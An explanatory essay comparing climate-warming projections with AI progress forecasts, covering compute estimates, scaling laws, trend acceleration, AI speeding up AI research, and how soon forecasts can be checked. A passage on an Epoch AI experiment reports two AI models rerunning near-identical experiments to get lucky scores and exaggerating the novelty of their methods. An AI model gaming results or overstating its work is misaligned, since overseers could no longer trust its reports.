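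Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Nesov concluded that some of these models had probably used less than a third of that. To make the lower figure fit the other evidence, Nesov also had to change assumptions that had depended on the higher one, about the model's size, the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips ran.

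Even the companies have incomplete information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges it can't see their data, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Total spending is easier to learn, but it is a poor guide to how much compute went into training any one model. A company also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and may spend more on either without training a larger model. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although compute in general was growing about as fast as they had predicted. They were very unsure because little information was public.

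Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe, and Kaplan wrote that it accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Using effective compute makes this difficulty look smaller than it is, because researchers can't measure effective compute directly and have to infer the gain from better algorithms from how well models perform. If a new model does much better than its training compute would suggest, a forecaster can always say that effective compute grew faster than expected and that the predicted response to it was right. Nobody can test that explanation without measuring the algorithms separately, as Patel and Han did on a small scale.

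This is why an AI forecast usually can't be corrected the way Hansen's was. Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow 1,000-fold and an index to rise 30 points as a result, or 10 points per tenfold increase. The index actually rises 20 points. If effective compute grew 100-fold, the response was 10 points per tenfold increase, as predicted, and the forecaster was wrong only about the driver. But if that estimate of growth could be off by a factor of three either way, the true growth could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 300-fold, and the response anywhere from 8 to 13 points. The predicted 10 points could be too low, too high or right.

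Publishing results without the inputs only partly helps. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A graph of loss against release date can't show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

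Outside inspectors can see more, but may not be able to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information and then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other forecasters can't put the missing figures into their own models.

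The secrecy may be easing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between uses, and includes the company's first set of figures. Regular reports from all the leading companies would let forecasters check their assumptions about compute, but not their assumptions about algorithms.

### When people react to the forecast

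A forecast can also change the drivers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that halocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. These gases also warm the Earth, so the agreement is one reason Hansen's Scenario B, published a year later, had too much forcing. Emissions cuts made in response to warming projections also leave scenarios that assume no cuts with too much forcing. Climate scientists can deal with this by publishing scenarios with and without new policies.

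AI forecasts can push the drivers of progress up or down. An accurate scaling law gives a company a reason to spend more, because the company can predict how much better a larger model will be. Similarly, after Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, chipmakers later used his prediction as a timetable for their research, which helped to make it come true.

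A forecast of dangerous abilities can have the opposite effect. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits for measures such as pretraining loss, and that no company pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. According to Nesov, Anthropic has already delayed one large training run until January 2027 as a voluntary step towards slowing down. If companies adopt limits on loss, they will probably use small runs to predict whether a planned model would cross one. A company that cancels a run because of such a prediction will not find out whether the prediction was accurate.

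## What happens to a forecast when the trend itself changes?

Any forecast that extends a trend goes wrong when the trend changes. Climate scientists can anticipate some of these changes because they can calculate how a change in the drivers of warming will affect its rate. Warming has probably sped up since about 2013, and climate models had projected some acceleration. AI progress sped up in 2024, when developers found a new way to improve their models, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the scaling laws for pretraining. Progress appears to have sped up again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic, largely because AI now helps with AI research. Forecasters disagree about whether that help will keep compounding.

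### Is global warming speeding up?

From the 1970s to the early 2010s, the Earth warmed by about 0.2°C per decade. It is hard to tell whether the rate has changed since then, because internal variability can hide a change or look like one. In the early 2000s some people thought warming had slowed or stopped, but later analysis found that the slowdown was never statistically significant.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tried to make any change easier to see by removing three natural influences. They treated each of five temperature records as a sum:

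temperature = smooth trend + El Niño + volcanoes + sun + remaining noise

Scientists track these influences separately, through water temperatures in the Pacific, the thickness of volcanic haze and the number of sunspots. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how strongly global temperature responds to each one and how many months the response takes, then subtracted the effects.

They then tested whether a smooth curve, or two straight lines meeting at a bend, fitted the years since 1970 better than a single straight line. A computer chose the date of the bend. Being free to choose the date makes it easier to find a bend by chance, so they used simulated random data to set a stricter standard. Neither alternative beat the straight line with 95% confidence in the original records, but both did with more than 98% confidence in the adjusted records, where the bend came between February 2013 and February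 2014.

After the bend, four of the five records warmed by about 0.35°C per decade and the fifth by 0.42°C. The smooth curve gives a current rate of only 0.25°C to 0.29°C. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the higher figures because they agree better with trends over successive ten-year periods. The evidence that warming has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate.

In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), the climate scientist Nathan Lenssen calls the methods generally sound but points out that no acceleration is detectable in the unadjusted temperatures. The adjustments are imperfect, but the statistical tests treat them as exact. Errors in the adjustments matter most for 2023 and 2024, when a strong El Niño added to the heat. Without those two years, only two of the five adjusted records show an acceleration with 95% confidence.

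*Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) reports that other climate scientists are divided. Hausfather considers removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and has more confidence in a rate of 0.27°C per decade. Michael Mann sees no acceleration over the past ten years. Claudie Beaulieu used the same bend test on unadjusted data in 2024 and found no significant bend. She welcomes the new result but warns that the faster warming may be temporary.

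### Did climate models expect it?

A forecaster who extended the old trend would have missed any acceleration, but climate models, on average, projected faster warming. In Lenssen's analysis of the CMIP6 models whose transient climate response is in the likely range, average warming rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C per decade in 2013–2025. Individual runs varied so much that the trends for the two periods overlap, which helps explain why the change is hard to detect on the one real Earth.

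The most likely cause is cleaner air, which contains fewer cooling aerosols. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because aerosol cooling weakened. With the IPCC's best estimate of the transient climate response, 1.8°C, these figures give

0.4 × 1.8 ÷ 3.7 = 0.19°C per decade

0.6 × 1.8 ÷ 3.7 = 0.29°C per decade

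Both rates are close to the models' averages. The same physical relationship produced them, and only the forcing changed. The calculation is rough, so the close match is partly luck.

The models' results for the second period were only partly a forecast, because several of those years had already happened when the models were run. The calculation also suggests that cleaner air can add to the warming rate only for a limited time, because aerosol cooling can't fall below zero. After that, the rate will depend mostly on greenhouse gases.

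### A new way to improve AI

Until 2024, AI developers improved their models mainly through larger and better pretraining runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Users can also let the model work longer on a hard question, which uses more computing power each time but often gives a better answer.

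The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models from the same pretrained model, so a forecast of pretraining loss would have been the same for both. V3 came out in December 2024 and scored 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1, the reasoning model, came out 25 days later and scored 139.7. At the pace Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months. GPT-4.5, which came from OpenAI's largest pretraining run at the time, was released in February 2025 and scored 5 points less than the company's reasoning model o1.

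Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress as a whole had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four measures of AI, then checked how well each curve predicted the later results, mainly over the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of the measures: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score on mathematics tests. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

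The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests how well models write machine learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress could therefore have sped up only on some kinds of task, although WeirdML also has just one year of results from before reasoning models.

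As with warming, showing that the trend changed is easier than describing the new one. Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted Epoch AI's data nearly as well as the two straight lines, but they give very different forecasts for later years. The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which puts the change five months before o1 appeared. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues note that their method tests for a single break, while a real acceleration may be gradual.

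A forecaster who extended the old trend of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have predicted a record of about 144 for April 2026. AI passed that level in March 2025, and the record in April 2026 was 162, so the forecaster would have missed about half the gain in two years. Someone who extended warming of 0.2°C per decade from 2013 would have missed about a third of the gain in 12 years if the true rate was 0.30°C.

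### Are there scaling laws for the new methods?

Researchers have found some scaling laws outside pretraining, but have tested them over much shorter ranges than the laws for pretraining. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published graphs in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and similarly with the compute used to answer each question.

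The most thorough public study came in October 2025 from Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. (GPUs are the chips used to train AI.) They found that scores during reinforcement learning followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run correctly predicted the score at 100,000 hours.

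That was an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with 300 for Marin's forecast of pretraining loss. The curve also has a ceiling that depends on the training recipe, and a recipe that does better in a short run can have a lower ceiling, so a developer comparing recipes in small runs could pick the wrong one. The formula predicts scores on problems like those used in training, so it helps little in forecasting what the model will do on other tasks.

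Some of the early gains may also have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it still used little compute. If a developer spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, it can multiply that amount by ten with little increase in total compute. A second tenfold increase makes reinforcement learning use as much compute as pretraining, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures for 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

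Epoch AI's index shows no such slowdown so far. The highest score on it was 162.5 in June 2026, and the recent trend of 14 points a year would have raised that to about 168 by early November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then. The forecast may still be right about reinforcement learning, since other improvements could have made up for a slowdown there.

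### Do new methods break the trend or continue it?

The events of 2024 support the view that an AI trend is only as reliable as the method behind it. In early 2024, even someone who knew the scaling laws for pretraining perfectly could not have used them to forecast reasoning models. The laws still held, with loss falling as compute grew much as before, but they no longer covered the main source of improvement. On this view, any AI forecast for more than a few years ahead is partly a forecast of inventions, which a fitted curve can't predict.

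The opposite view is that total progress can be smooth even when each method runs out. Many laboratories look for improvements at once, and they put more effort into new methods when the old ones become expensive. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 successive models from three companies set records on Epoch AI's index, and their scores followed a nearly straight line. A forecaster could have extended that line without knowing what the companies would invent. In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for AI agents would all keep producing gains until 2028, and so far they have.

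The record fits the second view for periods of a year or two, but that line held for less than two years and was about twice as steep as the earlier one. If new methods had only replaced old ones in time, the slope should have stayed the same in 2024. Forecasters who believed in a smooth trend also had to choose which trend to extend, and Todd's compromise between the old and new rates proved too low.

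### Feedback in the climate

Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, can also change a trend. Let f be the extra warming that they add for each degree of warming. Then

eventual warming = warming without feedbacks ÷ (1 − f)

Doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks. If f is 0.5, that warming leads to another 0.6°C, which leads to another 0.3°C, and so on, for a total of 2.4°C.

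| f | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.3 | 1.7°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

The same error in f matters more when f is high. If the best estimate is 0.6 and the true value is 0.5, the projection is 0.6°C too high. If the true value is 0.7, the projection is 1°C too low. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this formula to explain why scientists had found it so hard to rule out a very high climate sensitivity. Even if the uncertainty about f is symmetrical, the uncertainty about warming is lopsided, with a long tail of high values. Learning somewhat more about clouds or water vapour does little to shorten that tail.

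Later history partly supports them. The IPCC's old range for climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, corresponds to f between 0.20 and 0.73. Its 2021 range, 2.5°C to 4°C, corresponds to f between 0.52 and 0.70. Scientists ruled out a wide band of low values of f, which removed 1°C from the bottom of the sensitivity range. They had to lower the upper limit on f by only 0.03 to remove 0.5°C from the top, but it took them decades to justify that change.

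All of these values are below 1, so each round of extra warming is smaller than the last and the total is limited. At f = 1 the rounds would never shrink, and the formula would give no finite answer.

### When would AI research speed itself up?

AI systems that do AI research could create a different kind of feedback. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

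Whether the loop would make progress faster and faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists and AI forecasters often use a simple model of this. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, but research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. In general,

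time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that r never changes.

| r | Second doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 6 years |
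| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 years |

Two forecasters who put r at 0.8 and 1.2 would disagree by only about four months on when the second doubling happens, but by 18 years on when a thousandfold gain does. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. AI forecasters therefore can't say whether r is above or below 1, whereas climate scientists are confident that f is well below 1.

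The model is too simple to give dates. Developers will keep adding chips, which can sustain growth even when r is below 1. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because the doublings would come faster and faster until infinitely many happened within a few years. The model also leaves out anything AI researchers need besides chips to run on.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

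Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. The finding surprised some close observers, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

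To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
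2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so a threefold gain from labour alone takes nine times as much labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The boost to labour therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and by now it may need to be about tenfold.

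Anthropic's staff informally estimate that its internal models speed them up about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are not very good at judging their own productivity, and Cotra describes the calculation as very uncertain.

More objective figures can also be ambiguous. In a July note, METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in the amount of code produced. This could mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast and researchers had moved on to other bottlenecks. It could also mean that coding had sped up much less but extra code was very valuable. Even faster coding would affect progress differently in the two cases. If half of a researcher's work is coding and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output.

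Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI could be less than a year from doing AI research without people, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Both conclusions assume that AI's contribution will keep growing as it has recently. One year of faster progress is weak evidence for that, because a one-time boost would look much the same at first.

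### Can AI invent training methods, and what could slow it down?

A more direct test is whether AI can make a discovery of its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method invented by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method was too new for either model to have read about it.

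Sol, apparently by copying older methods, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. People would have to check such work carefully, which would reduce the time it saves.

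Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. The result covers only one task and models that are no longer the newest, so it doesn't show how soon AI will succeed. It also doesn't contradict METR's finding, because AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas.

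The supply of chips could limit the feedback even if AI's ideas improve. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies can't speed that up as easily as they can start more copies of a model. In Cotra's calculation, extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. But if some questions can be settled only by a large training run, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers would mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested. Better algorithms would reduce the computing each experiment needs, but methods that work only at large scale would still need large tests.

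Another possible limit is that much research is hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answer, and there is no automatic way to mark the choice of a research question. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI was improving faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

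The gap in checkability also affects the evidence, because METR measured Anthropic's progress mostly on tasks with clear answers. AI could be improving twice as fast on those tasks while improving more slowly at the parts of research that are harder to measure. If those parts limit overall progress, forecasters who extend the benchmark trend will expect too much acceleration, but if AI learns to do them too, those who extend the older trend will expect too little.

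## How soon can a forecast be checked, and what does a quick check show?

Testing a warming projection takes about 20 years, because the random ups and downs in global temperature are several times larger than one year's warming. AI forecasters can check many predictions within months, and some have used the results to improve their methods. But these results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because one surprise can decide many questions at once. Accuracy on short-term questions has also been little help so far in judging who is right about the long term.

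### How many years does it take to see a trend?

Since the 1970s the Earth has warmed by about 0.02°C a year, while internal variability typically makes a single year about 0.1°C warmer or cooler than the trend. Researchers estimate the trend by fitting a straight line to the yearly temperatures. If the ups and downs are independent from year to year, the 95% margin on the slope of that line is

margin = 1.96 × s × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

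Here s is the typical size of the ups and downs and n is the number of years. If s is 0.1°C, ten years of data give a margin of about 0.02°C a year, or 0.2°C per decade. A trend of 0.2°C per decade is about the same size as the margin, so it is barely visible. After 20 years the margin is 0.08°C per decade, and the same trend is clear. According to Skeptical Science, doubling the length of the record makes the estimated trend about 2.8 times as precise, because the longer record has more points, spread over more time.

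El Niño or a volcanic eruption can affect temperatures two years in a row, so ten years of data contain less information than ten independent readings. Wigley, Santer and Lanzante describe how to allow for this in a statistical appendix to a US government report. A common correction multiplies the margin by √((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), where r is the share of one year's departure from the trend that carries over to the next. The last column of the table uses r = 0.5 as an illustration.

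| Years of data | Margin if years are independent | Margin if half carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.22°C per decade | ±0.37°C per decade |
| 15 | ±0.12°C per decade | ±0.20°C per decade |
| 20 | ±0.08°C per decade | ±0.13°C per decade |
| 30 | ±0.04°C per decade | ±0.07°C per decade |

Testing a projection can take longer than detecting warming. Hansen's Scenario B projected warming of 0.29°C per decade from 1984, but the Earth warmed by 0.23°C per decade. Telling these rates apart requires a margin of error below 0.06°C per decade, which takes about 24 years of data even if temperature fluctuations are independent from year to year. RealClimate's comparison now covers 42 years, with a margin of error of 0.02°C or 0.03°C per decade.

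Satellite measurements show that a single decade can be misleading. Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, calculated every possible trend in the temperature of the lower atmosphere between 1979 and 2010. In one satellite record, 10-year trends ranged from −0.05°C to 0.44°C per decade, while 20-year trends ranged only from 0.15°C to 0.25°C per decade. The 20-year range is narrow partly because any two 20-year periods in a 32-year record share at least eight years. But climate models gave a similar result, and Santer and colleagues concluded that it takes at least 17 years of data to identify a human effect on these temperatures.

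Many researchers nonetheless tried to interpret shorter trends. Risbey (2018) reports that more than 200 articles discussed a "pause" in warming, usually based on a decade or two of data. Between 1998 and 2012, 111 of 114 CMIP5 simulations warmed faster than the Earth did, which made the models look much too sensitive. But 1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, so starting there made the later warming look slow. *Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) found no real change in the trend during the supposed pause or the record heat of 2014 to 2016. RealClimate now describes the long-term trends in the CMIP5 models as a good fit to the observed temperatures, so sharply reducing the models' projected warming in 2012 would have made them less accurate.

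This is why Hausfather and colleagues left the 2007 IPCC projection out of their main analysis. With only ten years of data, they estimated its skill score at 0.56, but it could have been anywhere from 0.35 to 0.92. Even with 16 years of data, the 2001 projection had a wider range, from 0.15 to 0.98. In *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections*, Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues (2022) later found that the models behind the 2007 report had projected slightly less warming than occurred.

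### Why an obsolete model's success still counts

Scientists have usually replaced a climate model by the time they can test it properly. Hausfather and colleagues describe nearly all the models in their study as obsolete for practical use.

The old models' success is still evidence for the new ones because both rely on the same physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared the same way in a model with three equations as in one with millions of grid boxes. If a model with only a few processes predicted several decades of warming, those processes probably control most of the long-run average, and newer models include them too. Old projections can also test the methods scientists use to judge new models. If a method would have led scientists in 1990 to reject a model that later proved accurate, they have reason to distrust that method.

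A new climate model can still be wrong in the parts that earlier models lacked or treated differently, as the "hot models" in CMIP6 were. The earlier models' successes support the physics they share with the new model much more than they support a new formula for clouds.

AI forecasters can rely less on past successes than climate forecasters can, because AI training methods change more over time. A correct forecast of pretraining loss is evidence for a later forecast about a model trained with a similar recipe. It is much weaker evidence for a forecast about reasoning models, which improve mainly through a different kind of training.

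### What forecasters gain from quick results

Climate scientists can occasionally test their forecasts quickly, as they did after the eruption of Pinatubo, but AI forecasters can do so very often. One reason is that AI changes quickly compared with the uncertainty in measuring it. A year's warming is about a fifth of the usual yearly variation in temperature. On Epoch AI's index, a year's progress is about 14 points, while the uncertainty in one model's score is around 3. A forecaster who expects half the actual progress will usually find out within a year that the forecast was too low.

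Quick results let people correct their mistakes while the same methods are still in use. Todd began forecasting formally in August 2025, and by the end of that year he had corrected both of his early mistakes, one about the faster trend and one about benchmark curves. A climate modeller who made a comparable mistake in 1990 might have had to wait until 2010 to see it in the temperature record, although rechecking the physics could have exposed some errors sooner.

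Todd's later forecasts were more accurate, but it is hard to tell how much these corrections helped. Both tend to raise forecasts for benchmarks where scores are still low, and almost any change that raised forecasts would have improved them during a period of unusually fast progress. A year of slower progress would be a better test, because a forecaster who had learned the right lesson would then do better than one who had simply become more optimistic.

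### How many tests are ten resolved questions?

Faster progress since 2024 was the main cause of both of Todd's large misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. The benchmarks cover different subjects, but scores on both depend on reasoning models, so the two misses are closer to one failed test than to two. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament are likewise closer to one test than to four.

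We can estimate how much information such questions contain. If each pair of forecasting errors has a correlation of c, the average of k errors is only as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

| Correlation between errors | Effective number from 10 questions | Effective number from 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
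| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation is 0.5, ten benchmark questions give less information than two independent ones, and adding another 90 hardly helps. Nobody has measured the correlation well enough to say which row applies, but it is clearly not zero. Forecasters would learn more from questions about different periods or different things, such as revenue and public opinion.

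Forecasters can also make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn that this can happen because AI forecasters and developers often share social networks and incentives. If 400 people read the same news and argue on the same websites, their median forecast may be much less reliable than that of 400 independent forecasters.

Climate scientists have a similar problem. Each year's temperature is related to the previous year's, so the record contains fewer independent data points than years, and old projections that cover the same decades are tested against much of the same data. Climate scientists can partly make up for this by testing different predictions of the same theory, such as that the stratosphere will cool.

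### Are accurate short-term forecasters right about the long term?

If people who forecast the next few years accurately also tended to be right about the next century, we could use short-term questions to decide whom to trust about the long term. The 2022 tournament was partly meant to find out whether this is true, so its participants also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results were not much help in judging the long-term estimates.

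The study may have missed a real relationship between short-term skill and concern about AI. With only 38 resolved questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate. If measured accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with true skill, and true skill has a correlation of 0.4 with concern, we would expect a correlation of only 0.12 between measured accuracy and concern. With 169 participants, the margin of error is about 0.15, so the study could easily miss a correlation that small. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe about the long term, not whether they are right.

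The tournament also gave little evidence that participants could forecast the short term better than simple rules. The typical participant beat neither a forecast of "no change" nor one that extended the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change".

The "no change" rule has an advantage when questions concern rare events. Suppose 30 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives each a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated, while the rule assigns 0%. The forecaster scores better only if at least one event happens, and there is about a 55% chance that none will. A person can therefore estimate a rare danger more accurately than the rule does and still score worse for years, which makes short tournaments a poor way to judge forecasts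 of catastrophe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

The AI Digest survey had a similar result. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the respondents' good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for their median date of 2030, but those who expected it later were about as accurate, so the results don't favour either date. A year of benchmark scores may be compatible with both views, since people can agree about next year's models and disagree about what remains to be solved afterwards.

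### Forecasts that stay unchecked for decades

Broad milestones are the hardest AI forecasts to check. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

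Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts gave about a 60% chance that no such AI would exist by 2050, so its absence then would not make them wrong. If it arrived in the next few years, that would be stronger evidence against their forecast, but still only a single case.

A warming projection for 2050 is easier to check because it also gives a temperature for every year before then. If a model projects 0.8°C of steady warming over 40 years, about 0.4°C should have appeared after 20. AI forecasters can predict intermediate steps too. The same panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Researchers will know fairly soon whether these forecasts were right, but they disagree about how much closer such a step brings AI to human level.

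Until a milestone arrives, we can look at how forecasters revise their dates. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecasts were biased. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. Forecasting platforms and models based on compute have also moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. These revisions suggest that the older dates were too late, but they don't show whether forecasters have now moved too little or too far. In 2025, however, some prominent forecasters moved their dates later, while *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, reports slightly earlier ones.

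Older forecasts give little reason to trust the dates. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the general problem as slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome.

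### What would a record like the climate's require?

Hausfather and colleagues could test old projections because the modellers had published dated temperatures along with the carbon dioxide they assumed. AI forecasters could do the same by publishing a dated forecast for several years, along with the growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency they assumed. If companies disclosed enough about the actual growth in both, later researchers could correct the forecasts for errors in those assumptions, as was done for Hansen's projections.

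The forecast would also need a measure that still works when the forecast is checked. RealClimate has compared projections with observations since 2009, and it can include a projection from 1981 because temperature still means the same thing. AI forecasters have sometimes had to rely on a person's judgement instead. One question from the 2022 tournament, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will be clear, but it will depend partly on what Bostrom means by the term.

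Finally, the record would need enough independent cases. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving a 20% chance to events that happen 40% of the time. It takes about 16 independent questions for the expected gap to exceed the 95% margin. At ten independent questions a year, that takes less than two years. But if the errors within each year have a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and the test takes about nine years. It would take longer if one surprise affected several years in a row.
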